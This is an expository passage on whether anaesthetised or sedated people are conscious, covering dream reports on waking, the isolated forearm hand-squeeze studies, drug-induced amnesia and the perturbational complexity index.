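A better way to reduce forgetting is to put people under lightly enough that they can wake with the drug still running, ask them what they were experiencing, and let them drift off again. Cecconi, Montupil and colleagues (2024) describe one such procedure in *Cerebral characterization of sensory gating in disconnected dreaming states during propofol anesthesia*. The volunteer presses two keys in alternation while the propofol concentration rises in small steps, and counts as unresponsive after three minutes without key presses, speech or spontaneous movement. After a further wait, the researchers call the volunteer's name up to twice, then shake the shoulders, then pinch the forearm. If none of this works, they lower the concentration slightly and try again until the volunteer can wake and speak intelligibly. They ask what the volunteer was experiencing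 and whether the volunteer had heard any of the sounds they had been playing, because a sound can enter a dream without waking the dreamer. Casey and colleagues similarly used repeated awakenings to look for differences in the EEG.

Valli and colleagues applied the design to anaesthetic drugs and natural sleep in the same people. They gave dexmedetomidine to 20 healthy men in their twenties and propofol to another 19. As the dose rose, each man listened to sets of ten sentences and squeezed a left or right handle to show whether the last word made sense. He counted as unresponsive when he answered none of the ten. The researchers scanned his brain, then called his name and nudged his shoulder. If he responded, they asked at once whether he had had a dream, scanned him again, and gave him a full interview about seven and a half minutes after that question, with the drug still running at the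 same rate. If he became unresponsive again, they repeated the procedure. Finally, they raised the dose by half, scanned him again, stopped the drug and interviewed him after he recovered.

About 18 weeks later, 37 of the men returned after 30 hours without sleep. The researchers let them fall asleep in the scanner, woke them from non-REM sleep and asked the same questions. Non-REM sleep is the stages without rapid eye movements, and people tend to report fewer vivid dreams from it. Comparing each man with himself removes much of the effect of differences in how well people usually remember their dreams.

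The researchers sorted the interviews into three groups. In a *content report*, the man described something he had experienced. In a *white report*, he had a strong impression that he had experienced something but could not say what. In the remaining interviews, he was sure he had experienced nothing.

| Report on waking | Dexmedetomidine (46 interviews) | Propofol (30) | Both drugs (76) | Non-REM sleep (73) |
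|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 31 (67%) | 22 (73%) | 53 (70%) | 47 (64%) |
| White | 7 (15%) | 0 | 7 (9%) | 5 (7%) |
| No recall | 8 (17%) | 8 (27%) | 16 (21%) | 21 (29%) |

The men gave content reports about as often after the drugs as after sleep. But the study was small, and its results are compatible with a true rate after the drugs anywhere from 10 percentage points lower than after sleep to 20 points higher.

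The 70% covers more than dreaming. Of the 53 content reports from the drug experiment, 33 included dreaming and 47 included "memory incorporation", the researchers' term for people, objects or sensations from the laboratory that the man had encountered before he became unresponsive. About half included both. One man reported that his girlfriend sat beside him on the scanner bed while they talked about holiday plans. Counting only the 33 interviews with dreaming lowers the rate from 70% to 43%, so a good part of the difference between this study and the hospital trials depends on whether other experiences are counted along with dreams.

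Only three of the 53 reports included awareness, which meant describing events during the session that the man could not have anticipated. The researchers accept that the true number may be higher. A man who remembers hearing chairs move in the next room may be recalling the time before he went under, or he may have heard them while unresponsive. Some experiences they classed as disconnected may therefore have been connected. They suspect the boundary is gradual, with sounds and touches from outside mixing with memories and dreams.

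### Blanks and white reports

Valli and colleagues reject treating the 16 interviews with no recall as 16 periods of unconsciousness. They argue that a report without content, white or blank, shows only that the man had amnesia for the period. For a blank report, "amnesia" can mean only that he has no memory of the period, since there may have been nothing to forget.

Their own numbers seem to support their caution. If the 53 content reports are true, experience preceded at least 70% of the awakenings. The totals don't show how many of the other 23 awakenings followed experiences that the men forgot, and it could be all or none of them. Some forgetting certainly happened, because five times a man answered yes to the short question about dreaming but could no longer recall any content at the full interview. A surgical patient who isn't questioned until the next day has had far longer to forget.

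If we take white reports at face value, at least seven of the 23 awakenings followed a forgotten experience. But people might wake with the familiar feeling that a dream has just slipped away even when they had not dreamt. The interview also made a white report easy to give, because a man who said he had not dreamt then had to say whether he might have dreamt and forgotten it. All seven white reports in the drug experiment came after dexmedetomidine. The drug may leave people with a sense of having dreamt but remove the content, or the pattern may be chance, since the number is small and some of the men gave several interviews.

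### How far to trust a positive report

Reports with content can also be wrong. People sometimes fill a gap in memory with invented material and sincerely believe it, which psychologists call confabulation. Someone who wakes confused in a scanner and is asked about dreams could easily do this. In the same experiment, the men's answers to the short question and the full interview differed in 29 of 76 cases. Five of these were the forgotten dreams already mentioned. In nine others, a man was unsure at first but later described a dream, and in 15 he said no at first but later described something related to the laboratory.

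Confabulation is one explanation, but there are more ordinary ones. A man who is unsure may recall more once he has had a few minutes to think. The men were also still sedated during the second scan, so they may have described mind-wandering from that scan as if it came from the earlier period. The 15 men who changed from no to yes may have done so because most people wouldn't call hearing voices in a scanner room a dream, and only the full interview asked directly about the room. That question may have reminded them of something real or encouraged them to come up with something. Valli and colleagues found about as much of this material in earlier work with immediate interviews, so they doubt that the question or the delay explains all of it.

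Leading questions can distort memory. Pandit and colleagues cite the experiment in which people watched a film of a car crash and were then asked about the cars' speed. Those who heard the word "smashed" in the question gave higher estimates than those who heard "hit", and remembered broken glass that was not there. Pandit's group argues that patients who report awareness without prompting are unlikely to have made it up, because they would need detailed knowledge of how anaesthesia and surgery feel. The group says it is unknown whether the Brice interview ever creates false memories.

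Some people report being aware during general anaesthesia when they never had a general anaesthetic. Pandit and colleagues cite a study in which patients who had received other kinds of anaesthetic care reported awareness as often as those who had a general anaesthetic. In an American registry of awareness cases, about a third of the people whose notes researchers examined had not been under general anaesthesia. These people may have accurately remembered a real experience, such as a procedure under sedation, and been wrong only about whether they were meant to be unconscious. Even so, their reports are not evidence of consciousness under general anaesthesia.

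False reports distort a low rate more than a high one. If one patient in 1,000 gave a convincing false account of awareness, that would produce about 20 cases in a study the size of Sebel's, which found 25. This is why checkable details such as the tattoos matter. False reports could explain the 70% in the Valli experiment only if people confabulated after most awakenings, from ordinary sleep as well as from sedation. Some people probably did confabulate, but it is hard to believe that all of them did.

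Observers can rarely confirm anything in a dream, but there is some indirect support for the reports. *Bispectral Index Monitoring and Observer Rating Scale Correlate with Dreaming* reports that, after endoscopies under propofol, observers rated patients' faces on waking as more pleasant if the patients had dreamt. These ratings fit the mostly happy dreams that patients describe, and they do not depend on patients' answers. However, if the drug lifts patients' mood on waking, that might explain both their pleasant expressions and a readiness to report a pleasant dream.

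A reported dream can also be genuine without having occurred during surgery. In a study that Pandit and his co-authors discuss, Leslie and colleagues argued that surgical patients dream during recovery, not during the operation. The dreams were mostly pleasant, had no clear connection with the depth of anaesthesia or with events in surgery, and were reported close to waking. In a later study, the same group found that dreamers had more fast EEG activity and fewer sleep-like spindles in the last minutes before they woke. Patients can't reliably say when they dreamed. A patient who dreams for two minutes as the drug wears off is conscious for those two minutes, but we can't infer from the report whether they were conscious during the preceding two hours.

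Repeated awakenings reduce this problem, because a volunteer who responds to his name has little time to dream while waking up. The problem remains in the last stage of the Valli experiment, when 22 of 31 men gave content reports after receiving the higher dose. The full interview took place a median of 15 minutes after the researchers stopped propofol and 32 minutes after they stopped dexmedetomidine. By then, the average concentration in the blood had fallen to the level of the first awakening or below. The men may have been describing dreams from the recovery, so their reports don't show that deeper sedation leaves experience intact.

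### From light sedation to surgery

Valli and colleagues compare their doses to mild or moderate sedation, not surgical anaesthesia. Their volunteers usually woke when someone spoke their name and touched a shoulder, whereas a properly anaesthetised patient does not wake when a surgeon cuts into the abdomen. The high rate of experience in the experiment therefore shows that people can be conscious without responding to anything, but it is a poor estimate of how many surgical patients are conscious.

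The design also leaves out the people most like surgical patients. Ten of the 39 men could not be roused for the first interview, and they had more of the drug in their blood than those who could. In another volunteer study, *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, researchers managed to interview only 11 of the 30 volunteers who were unresponsive under sevoflurane, an inhaled anaesthetic. Five of the 11 described dreams or similar experiences, so the true rate among all 30 could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the other 19 had such experiences, to 80%, if all of them did. With one form of ketamine, nobody was fit to answer questions immediately after the infusion ended, so no rate can be calculated.

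Few experiments have used deeper anaesthesia. Sikka and colleagues describe one in which six volunteers received propofol, six xenon and six ketamine, all to the point of deep unresponsiveness. On waking, all six ketamine volunteers reported a dream, and none of the others did. As with any missing report, the propofol and xenon volunteers may have had no dreams or may have forgotten them. Six people per drug are also too few to establish how often people report dreams after each one.

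Surgery also differs from these experiments in ways that might lower or raise the number of reports. Surgical patients are older and sicker than the volunteers, and they usually get several drugs at once, some of which suppress memory as well as arousal. The loss of memory would lower the number of reports whatever the patients had experienced. But an incision is a far stronger stimulus than a voice in a quiet scanner room, and it can rouse a patient whom the same dose would otherwise keep unconscious. No volunteer in the Valli experiment had an operation, so its three reports of awareness in 76 interviews provide very little evidence of how often patients feel surgery.

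## Commands given during anaesthesia: the isolated forearm technique

In 1977 the anaesthetist M. E. Tunstall described a way to question patients during Caesarean sections under general anaesthesia, when a paralysing drug would normally stop them from answering. The method, now called the isolated forearm technique, keeps the drug out of one hand. A patient who hears an instruction can obey it immediately with that hand, so the answer doesn't depend on what the patient remembers later.

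### How the test works

The protocol in the University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2*, part of an international study of young adults, runs roughly as follows:

1. Before the operation, researchers check that the patient can follow the commands while awake.
2. The anaesthetist gives the drugs that should make the patient unconscious.
3. Staff inflate a cuff around the arm that has no drip in it, to 50 mmHg above the patient's peak blood pressure, so that blood stops flowing into the hand.
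4. The anaesthetist injects the paralysing drug, which the blood carries to the muscles everywhere else.
5. Just before the breathing tube goes in, a researcher says the patient's name and "squeeze my hand".
6. Within ten seconds of the tube passing the vocal cords, the researcher gives a longer series of commands. One asks the patient to squeeze twice if in pain.
7. A nerve stimulator confirms that the hand could still move, and after 20 minutes staff let the cuff down.

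If the hand is within reach, the researchers repeat the short commands at the first incision and every half hour after that. They inflate the cuff again before any further dose of the paralysing drug. They tell the anaesthetist about any response before the tube goes in, and the anaesthetist decides what to do.

A hand can close for reasons other than a command. Pressure on the palm may make it grip by reflex, and lightly anaesthetised people sometimes move at random. In *Isolated forearm technique*, a meta-analysis of the trials, Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) counted a patient as responding only if a verified movement followed a direct instruction, or if the patient made a purposeful movement to attract attention. The simplest way to verify a squeeze is to repeat the command at once and see whether the patient squeezes again, as researchers did in *Evaluation of Anesthetic Specific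 EEG Dynamics during State Transitions*. The question about pain is a harder test because the patient has to understand a conditional instruction, judge whether anything hurts, and squeeze twice instead of once.

The absence of a squeeze is weaker evidence of unconsciousness than a squeeze is of consciousness. The patient may hear the instruction but be too weak to obey it, particularly if the cuff is on their non-dominant arm. Linassi and colleagues suggest recording the electrical activity of the muscles in both arms, which might detect attempts to move that are too weak for anyone to feel. A patient who is dreaming, and so conscious but disconnected from their surroundings, would not respond.

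### How often patients respond

The best evidence about ordinary practice comes from two international studies in which the anaesthetists chose the drugs. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), led by Robert Sanders, tested 260 adults at six sites shortly after the breathing tube went in. Twelve (4.6%) responded, and five of the 12 squeezed a second time to say they were in pain. The responders' average age was 39, compared with 51 for the other patients. Half of the responders showed signs of bodily stress, so an anaesthetist who relied on such signs would have missed the other half. Among the patients who did not respond, 2.4% showed these signs.

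In that study, 11% of patients under 40 responded. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues found the same rate in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2023). They tested 338 people aged 18 to 40 at ten hospitals in six countries, and 37 responded. Nearly half of those who responded also signalled pain, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022).

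Women responded more often than men (31 of 232, or 13%, against 6 of 106, or 6%), and nobody has yet explained why. The raw rates differ by a factor of about 2.4, although the university's announcement calls the difference threefold. The adjusted odds ratio was 2.7, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 7.6, so the true difference could be small or very large.

To control for chance movement, Lennertz's team also spoke nonsense statements that asked for nothing. Thirteen patients moved after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the reverse. If the words made no difference, these 17 patients should have split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would happen by chance about 5% of the time. So the words probably mattered, but the evidence is not strong. For at least 20 of the 37 responders, the comparison did not separate command from nonsense, so they do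 not help to decide the question.

The meta-analysis gives a far higher figure than either study. Linassi and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 1,131 patients, 393 of whom (34.8%) responded at some point between the start of the anaesthetic and the end of surgery. An earlier review by Sanders, Tononi and colleagues (2012) found a median of 37%.

### Why the estimates range from 5% to 35%

The 34.8% is an average of very different results. The table shows some of the trials that Linassi and his colleagues pooled.

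| Operation and anaesthetic | Patients | Responded |
|---|---|---|
| Major gynaecological surgery, inhaled anaesthetic from the start | 68 | 0 |
| Routine surgery, tested after intubation (the 2017 cohort) | 260 | 12 (5%) |
| Major gynaecological surgery, isoflurane adjusted by a brain monitor | 34 | 11 (32%) |
| Major gynaecological surgery, midazolam and alfentanil | 32 | 23 (72%) |
| Caesarean section, light anaesthetic | 30 | 29 (97%) |
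| Major gynaecological surgery, intravenous drugs adjusted by a brain monitor | 12 | 12 (100%) |

The 2017 cohort made up almost a quarter of the patients in the meta-analysis but only 12 of the 393 responders. Without it, the pooled rate rises to 44%. Because the results differ so much, no average of them is a good estimate of how often patients respond in an ordinary operating theatre.

Much of the variation comes from how much anaesthetic the patients had, but light anaesthesia cannot be the whole explanation. Two anaesthetists who didn't know the results rated 16 of the 34 drug regimens as light. Of the 385 patients who had Caesarean sections, 202 (52%) responded. Anaesthetists have traditionally kept doses low in these operations because the drugs also reach the baby, and none of the women had a sedative beforehand. However, the regimens rated as light did not have a significantly higher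 response rate, and without the Caesareans and the 2017 cohort, the remaining trials still average 37%.

During surgery itself, responses more than ten minutes after the start were less common with an inhaled anaesthetic (a pooled 18%) than with intravenous drugs (48%). They were more common when the anaesthetist adjusted the dose to keep a brain monitor's score within a target range (57% against 19%). In at least two of these trials, however, the target kept the dose near the bottom of the usual clinical range. The low dose may have caused the responses, without the monitor's score showing that it was too low. Each comparison included few trials, and their results varied widely, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

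The studies also tested patients at different times. In the two international cohorts, the main result came from a single short period after intubation. Many of the older trials also tested patients during surgery, which gave each patient more chances to respond. The 2017 paper describes its figure of 4.6% as a conservative estimate of connected consciousness during operations.

The risk that a patient will respond to commands is particularly high in the minutes around intubation. Some anaesthetists give one injection to make the patient unconscious, then wait for the paralysing drug to work. While they wait, the level of anaesthetic in the brain falls. They then push a tube through the patient's throat, which is a powerful stimulus. Among patients in the 2017 cohort who were not on a wholly intravenous anaesthetic, those who were breathing an anaesthetic gas before the tube went in had about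 a fifth of the odds of responding. Lennertz and his colleagues found that giving anaesthetic continuously around intubation cut the odds by more than half.

A healthy young adult having a routine operation therefore has, on the best available estimate, an 11% chance of responding just after intubation. For adults of all ages, the estimate is nearer 5%. The chance of responding during the surgery itself is much less certain, because the trials that tested for it mostly used older methods or unusually low doses.

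### What responders remember

In the 2017 cohort, researchers questioned 253 of the 260 patients after surgery, and none recalled anything from the operation. In the later study, nobody remembered the commands, but one participant clearly recalled the surgery. That participant may or may not have been among the 37 who had responded.

The two studies had 49 responders in total, and none is known to have remembered a command. If the true chance of remembering one were 6%, a group of 49 would have no memories only about one time in twenty, so the chance is probably lower than that. This estimates *r*, the probability that someone who had an experience recalls it, for one kind of experience at one point in the anaesthetic. When *r* is that low, a patient's later report of remembering nothing hardly changes the odds that they were conscious. But a long period of pain might be easier to remember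 than a brief and rather dull request to squeeze someone's hand.

The older trials found more recall. Of the 485 patients asked about their memories in those trials, 203 had responded to commands and 30 recalled something of the surgery. Five of the 30 are listed under a trial in which nobody responded, but that entry may be a mistake because the paper's title reports an "absence of memory". Even if the other 25 had all been responders, only 12% of responders would have recalled anything.

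In the trial with midazolam and alfentanil, 23 of 32 patients responded during the operation and at most three remembered it. Ian Russell, the anaesthetist who ran the trial, described the result as "general amnesia" rather than "general anaesthesia". The drug combination is uncomfortably close to Dennett's imaginary mixture of curare and a drug that wipes out memory, although alfentanil is a strong painkiller and Dennett's mixture contained none.

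### How a drug can remove memory and spare the response

A patient needs to keep the words "squeeze my hand" in mind for only a few seconds to obey them, but reporting the command that evening requires a lasting memory, which depends on the hippocampus. A drug could therefore prevent patients from reporting the command later without preventing them from obeying it.

Anaesthetics impair memory in two ways that are easy to confuse. Nearly any sedative makes people drowsy, and a drowsy person takes in less. Benzodiazepines such as midazolam have a further effect, which can remove memory for events even in someone who is hardly sedated. Researchers comparing several intravenous drugs separated weak storage from rapid loss by fitting a curve to how memory fades:

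m(t) = a × t^(−b)

Here *m* is the strength of the memory after time *t*, *a* is its initial strength, and *b* is how fast it fades. Drowsiness mainly lowers *a*. If a drug mainly raises *b*, people can take in what they hear but forget it unusually quickly.

Suppose, for illustration, that two patients each have a 0.9 chance of recalling a command one minute after hearing it. If *b* is 0.1 for the first patient, the chance is still about 0.7 after ten minutes and 0.5 after four hours. If *b* is 0.8 for the second, it falls to 0.14 after ten minutes and 0.01 after four hours. An observer at the operating table could not tell these patients apart, but in an interview that evening the first might remember the command and the second almost certainly would not.

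The etomidate experiments on mice show a biological basis for this separation. Etomidate strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, on GABA-A receptors. Those with an α5 subunit are especially common in the hippocampus. Etomidate sedates mice without that subunit as easily as normal mice but doesn't impair their memory, so amnesia and sedation must depend at least partly on different receptors. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* also distinguishes amnesia from the hypnotic, or sleep-inducing, effect of anaesthetics.

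Etomidate was also the main induction drug in a trial of the isolated forearm technique. Eight, seven and two patients responded around the time of intubation in the three groups of ten, and only one of the 30 recalled anything afterwards. This is what one would expect if etomidate suppressed memory more readily than responses. But the patients also had other drugs, including a sedative beforehand, so the trial cannot show that the α5 receptors were responsible.

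### What does a squeeze show?

Pandit, Russell and Wang published a debate in 2015 about how to interpret a patient's hand squeeze. Pandit, whose work on patients' reports appeared in the previous section, thinks researchers read too much into it. Russell, who led trials that supplied a quarter of the patients in the meta-analysis, thinks it is more dangerous to underestimate its significance.

Pandit reviewed 31 trials and argued that responses come in grades. Some patients do nothing, some obey a command, and a few move unprompted to alert the researcher. He proposed a numerical scale for these responses and took each grade to reflect a different degree of unconsciousness. He thinks an anaesthetic can impair consciousness enough for surgery while leaving some wakefulness and even some capacity to remember, a state he calls *dysanaesthesia*. Patients in this state may be aware of events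 but indifferent to them and free of pain, sometimes as if the events were happening to somebody else.

Pandit's main evidence was Russell's 34-patient trial in the table. Live Science's *Strange New State of Consciousness Could Exist, Researcher Says* reported his argument in 2013. A third of the patients moved their fingers when asked, but none did so spontaneously in response to the surgery. Someone awake and in agony, with one hand free, would surely use it. Pandit thought that an indifferent state would also explain why far more patients mention awareness when an interviewer asks about it than come forward on their own, since patients who weren't bothered by it would have little reason to bring it up.

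Russell and Wang replied that the grades are not so distinct and that the technique rules out the higher ones. This is a serious objection, because a heavily drugged patient may not realise that one hand still works, especially after trying and failing to move the rest of the body. The hand has also been without fresh blood for several minutes. Russell and Wang argued that the safest policy is to treat any response as a sign of awareness, because an anaesthetist who dismisses a squeeze may leave a patient awake. Pandit agrees that the technique is useful in the clinic and for research.

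The later cohorts count against Pandit's most reassuring assumption, that the responders in Russell's trial were not in pain because they did not move unprompted. When researchers asked about pain directly, five of 12 responders in one study and nearly half of 37 in the other reported some. These patients had just had a tube put down the throat and had not yet had surgery, and those who reported no pain may well have been as comfortable as Pandit supposes. But not moving unprompted is a poor guide to comfort if so many people report pain only when asked.

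Pandit and his opponents disagree partly about what "conscious" means. When he denied that the responders in Russell's trial were conscious, he meant that their state of mind differed from normal consciousness. If consciousness is experience, a patient who is aware of the operation but doesn't mind it is conscious and connected to the surroundings. Pandit and Russell can therefore agree that such a patient has some experience and still disagree about how rich or unpleasant it is.

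A more radical sceptic would say that the patient experiences nothing and the brain handles the command automatically. People having an absence seizure, a brief lapse of awareness in epilepsy, can sometimes follow simple instructions with little or no awareness of doing so, and a single squeeze that the patient does not repeat might be similar. Two squeezes in answer to a question about pain are much harder to explain this way, because the answer depends on how the patient feels and not only on the words. The sceptic could reply that the brain might register the injury and produce the answer without any feeling. But the same could be said of a person who is wide awake, so the sceptic needs an independent reason to think that anaesthetised patients obey commands differently from everyone else. Neurologists face a similar problem when a brain-injured patient responds to instructions only with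 changes in brain activity.

### Patients who are not paralysed

Many operations don't require a paralysing drug, and Bonhomme and colleagues point out that anaesthetists can give the same commands during these operations without a cuff. If a third of anaesthetised patients could obey, anaesthetists should easily see them do so.

Researchers gave spoken commands to 100 consecutive patients during urological surgery, every two minutes from the start of the anaesthetic until they were fully awake. The patients received fentanyl and propofol first, then isoflurane with nitrous oxide. Twenty-four of them moved during surgery and needed more anaesthetic, but nobody moved in response to a command. Even patients who were moving to expel the airway device at the end did not obey until they had woken up. If the true response rate had been 5%, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing no responders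 among 100 patients.

Pandit (2025), in *Absence of Movement to Command With a Pseudo-"Isolated Forearm Technique"*, again reported no movement to command in unparalysed patients who were breathing for themselves. A team at Hitachi General Hospital in Japan then tried the benzodiazepine remimazolam, giving eight commands to each of 100 unparalysed patients just after inserting an airway device. One woman responded, squeezing once when told to squeeze and only once when told to squeeze twice if it hurt. She remembered nothing afterwards and did no better than chance when tested on words played during the anaesthetic.

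At least three differences could explain the gap between paralysed and unparalysed patients. Anaesthetists may keep unparalysed patients more deeply anaesthetised, because they give more of the drug to a patient who starts to move, and a paralysed patient gives no such warning. They gave more to 24 of the urology patients for this reason, perhaps before those patients came close to waking. The stimulus may also differ. In the Hitachi and urology studies, the airway device sat above the vocal cords, which is less irritating than a tube between them, and nobody had a tight cuff on one arm.

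Paralysis may also change the patient's state of mind. In *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, Pandit (2026) proposes a role for the "efference copy network". An efference copy is a duplicate of a command to the muscles, which the brain uses to predict what the movement will feel like. In a paralysed patient the movement does not happen, and the mismatch might conceivably affect awareness, though no one has tested this directly yet.

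The urology result is a good reason not to apply the one-in-three figure to anaesthesia in general, but it does not show that paralysed patients' squeezes are meaningless. Unparalysed patients do obey commands when the anaesthetic is light enough, as the seven spinal patients did when they lifted their legs. To find out whether paralysis itself matters, researchers would need to compare paralysed and unparalysed patients who had the same drugs, the same doses and the same kind of tube.

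### Does pain that nobody remembers harm the patient?

When the young adults' results came out, Sanders reassured the public that it was "very important to note that patients did not remember responding to the commands". Their forgetting is reassuring about what happens after the operation, but it has no bearing on what they felt at the time, when nearly half of those who could answer reported that they were in pain.

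Forgetting arguably removes most of the harm. People who remember being awake during surgery can suffer for years, and in one study as many as 70% developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Pain is also worse when a person fears it and expects more. Someone who forgets each moment soon after it passes may be less able to build up that dread, so a drug that blocks memory could reduce suffering during the operation as well as after it. If Pandit is right about dysanaesthesia, some responders feel no distress in the first place.

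These arguments show that forgotten pain is often less bad than remembered pain, but it is still bad because it hurts at the time. Fear needs only a few seconds of memory, and a patient who can follow a two-part instruction has at least that much. Most people would refuse Dennett's curare mixture even if they were guaranteed to remember nothing, presumably because they care about the hours on the table as well as the years afterwards. Dread of the operation is probably not their only reason, since it is hard to believe that patients would have no complaint if a surgeon gave them the mixture without telling them.

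An anaesthetist who sees a squeeze can give more anaesthetic, which should make the patient unconscious again, or a painkiller to treat the pain. In Russell's trial, the doctors increased the dose when a patient responded. Midazolam can calm a frightened patient and stop new memories from forming, but it does not reliably erase memories of what has already happened, and it does not relieve pain.

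Blocking memory is easier to defend when the memory itself would cause the harm. During a biopsy, a woman who was awake heard someone say that the tissue was cancerous and became extremely upset. The anaesthetist immediately gave her propofol to stop her from remembering the remark, and it worked. She had not consented, and there was no time to ask her because the drug has to act before the memory consolidates. A separate question is whether the anaesthetist should have told her afterwards.

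Anaesthetists could ask patients for their wishes beforehand. A patient might agree to be given a memory-blocking drug if they show signs of waking, or might prefer to know what happened to them. This conversation could, however, frighten many people about something that few will ever remember. The usual figure of one or two remembered cases per thousand makes this objection seem stronger than it is for patients in their twenties, about one in ten of whom respond after intubation. Continuing the anaesthetic between the first injection and the breathing tube, already standard practice in Australia, would reduce the risk without requiring the patient to decide anything.

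## Brain measures meant to detect experience without a report

The isolated forearm test misses a patient who is dreaming, and if the drugs have also blocked memory, that patient will report nothing afterwards. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of experience in brain activity. The best-known measure is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how varied and widespread the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. In one small experiment, it perfectly separated volunteers who reported dreams from those who reported nothing, but in a later experiment a closely related measure did not separate such groups at all.

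### What changes when people stop responding

The cortex stays partly active under anaesthetics. As people lose responsiveness under propofol, electrodes inside the skull record a slow wave of less than one cycle per second. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, neurons can still fire, but only during certain phases of this wave. Neighbouring neurons keep much of their fine timing relative to each other, while activity across distant areas becomes fragmented. Presumably, signals from one area often reach another while its neurons are silent.

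Under anaesthesia, the basic auditory and visual networks stay fairly well connected. Links weaken most between the frontal and parietal lobes, and between these lobes and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Feedback from frontal to parietal cortex also weakens. Such feedback is thought to carry context, such as what a person expects to hear, and it reaches certain large neurons at the far end of their long branches. Stimulating that far end made the neurons fire strongly in awake mice but not in anaesthetised ones. In two macaques given propofol, a rhythm shared by a touch area and a movement area broke down before the animals stopped responding. Afterwards, neurons that had reacted to both touch and sound reacted mainly to touch.

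Several theories of consciousness predict that experience needs this kind of long-range coordination. But a person anaesthetised with propofol differs from an awake one in at least four ways: they have a drug in their brain, they don't respond, they have lost contact with their surroundings, and they may have stopped having experiences. A measure that decreases under propofol could reflect any of these differences. To find out which, researchers have to keep some of them constant while the others vary.

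### How PCI works

PCI rests on the idea that a conscious brain is both integrated, meaning that its parts affect one another, and differentiated, meaning that they do not all do the same thing. Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced the index in 2013. It tests for both properties at once, by disturbing the cortex at one point and measuring what follows:

1. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse, which makes the neurons beneath it fire. The researchers repeat this a hundred times or more, about two seconds apart.
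2. An EEG cap, typically with about 60 electrodes, records the response. Averaging over all the pulses removes most of the activity that has nothing to do with them.
3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the currents arose. It then fills in a table, or *binary matrix*, with a row for each place and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the activity there clearly exceeded its level before the pulse, and 0 if it did not.
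4. A compression algorithm counts how many distinct patterns it needs to reproduce the matrix.
5. The researchers divide that count by the number they would expect from a random matrix of the same size with the same share of 1s. This is the normalisation.

The fourth step uses Lempel-Ziv compression, a relative of the method behind zip files. Reading from left to right, the algorithm ends a phrase as soon as it reaches a run of digits that it could not have copied from earlier in the string. Take the string 0001101001000101. The first phrase is 0. The algorithm can copy the next two zeros, because the copy may overlap the run it is copying from, but it has not met 001 before, so 001 is the second phrase. Continuing in this way gives six phrases:

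0 | 001 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 101

The last phrase is not new, since 101 also begins at the fifth digit, but the string ends there and the remainder counts as a phrase. An alternating string of the same length gives only three:

0 | 1 | 01010101010101

After the first two digits, the algorithm can copy each remaining digit from two places back. The count would still be three if the string had a million digits.

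For the whole matrix, the index is

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)

where

H = −q log₂q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Here *c* is the number of phrases, *L* is the number of entries in the matrix, and *q* is the share of entries that are 1. *H* is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable a single entry is. It is 0 if all the entries are the same and 1 if half of them are 1s. A long random string gives about LH/log₂L phrases, so PCI is *c* divided by that number.

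Suppose a matrix has 100,000 entries, of which 20% are 1s. *H* is then 0.72, and the algorithm would find about 4,350 phrases if the entries were in random order. If it finds 2,000, PCI is 0.46, and if it finds 900, PCI is 0.21. The formula is reliable only for long strings, so the values it would give for the two 16-digit examples, 1.57 and 0.75, are not meaningful PCI scores.

Researchers need a cut-off from people who can report before they can use PCI on people who cannot. Silvia Casarotto and colleagues set the usual one, 0.31, in 2016, using 150 people who could communicate when awake, some of them with brain injuries. They counted people as conscious when they were awake or reported an experience after REM sleep or ketamine, and as unconscious when they reported none after non-REM sleep or another anaesthetic. They took each person's highest value from several stimulation sites, and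 0.31 separated the two groups without error. The cut-off therefore depends on reports, which some critics regard as circular, and anyone who had an experience but forgot it would have been wrongly counted as unconscious.

### Propofol, xenon and ketamine compared

Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015), in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, compared volunteers under different anaesthetics, none of whom could be roused. This was the experiment in Sikka's review in which all six volunteers given ketamine reported dreams and none of the 12 given the other drugs did. The researchers measured PCI before and during anaesthesia.

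| Drug | Mean PCI awake | Mean PCI unresponsive (range) | Volunteers reporting dreams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | 0 of 6 |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | 0 of 6 |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) | 6 of 6 |

One volunteer given xenon thought they had felt something just before waking but could not recall it. The ketamine dreams were long and vivid, with a story and strong emotions, and had nothing to do with the laboratory.

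PCI fell for different reasons under propofol and xenon. Under propofol, the response stayed near the site of the pulse and died out quickly, so the cortex was not well integrated. Under xenon, the response spread across the cortex as one large, uniform wave, so the cortex was not differentiated. A measure of the response's size alone would have ranked xenon above wakefulness. Under ketamine, the peak of activity moved between distant areas much as it does during wakefulness. This happened even though the resting EEG contained occasional large slow waves and the volunteers were as hard to rouse as the others. In this experiment, PCI matched the reports better than behaviour did.

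Everyone who reported a dream in this comparison had taken ketamine, which, as Sikka and colleagues point out, makes it hard to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of dreaming. Unlike propofol, ketamine does not strengthen the effect of the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and it raises the level of acetylcholine, a transmitter involved in arousal. The drug might keep the cortex's response complex whether or not the person is dreaming.

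Two findings make this less likely. First, the pulse produces a complex response without any drug in REM sleep, when people nearly always dream. Second, ketamine does not always produce a complex response; its effect depends on the depth of anaesthesia and the part of the cortex, according to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms*. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (Arena, Comolatti and colleagues, 2021) found that rats' responses to an electrical pulse inside the skull became far simpler under propofol and sevoflurane.

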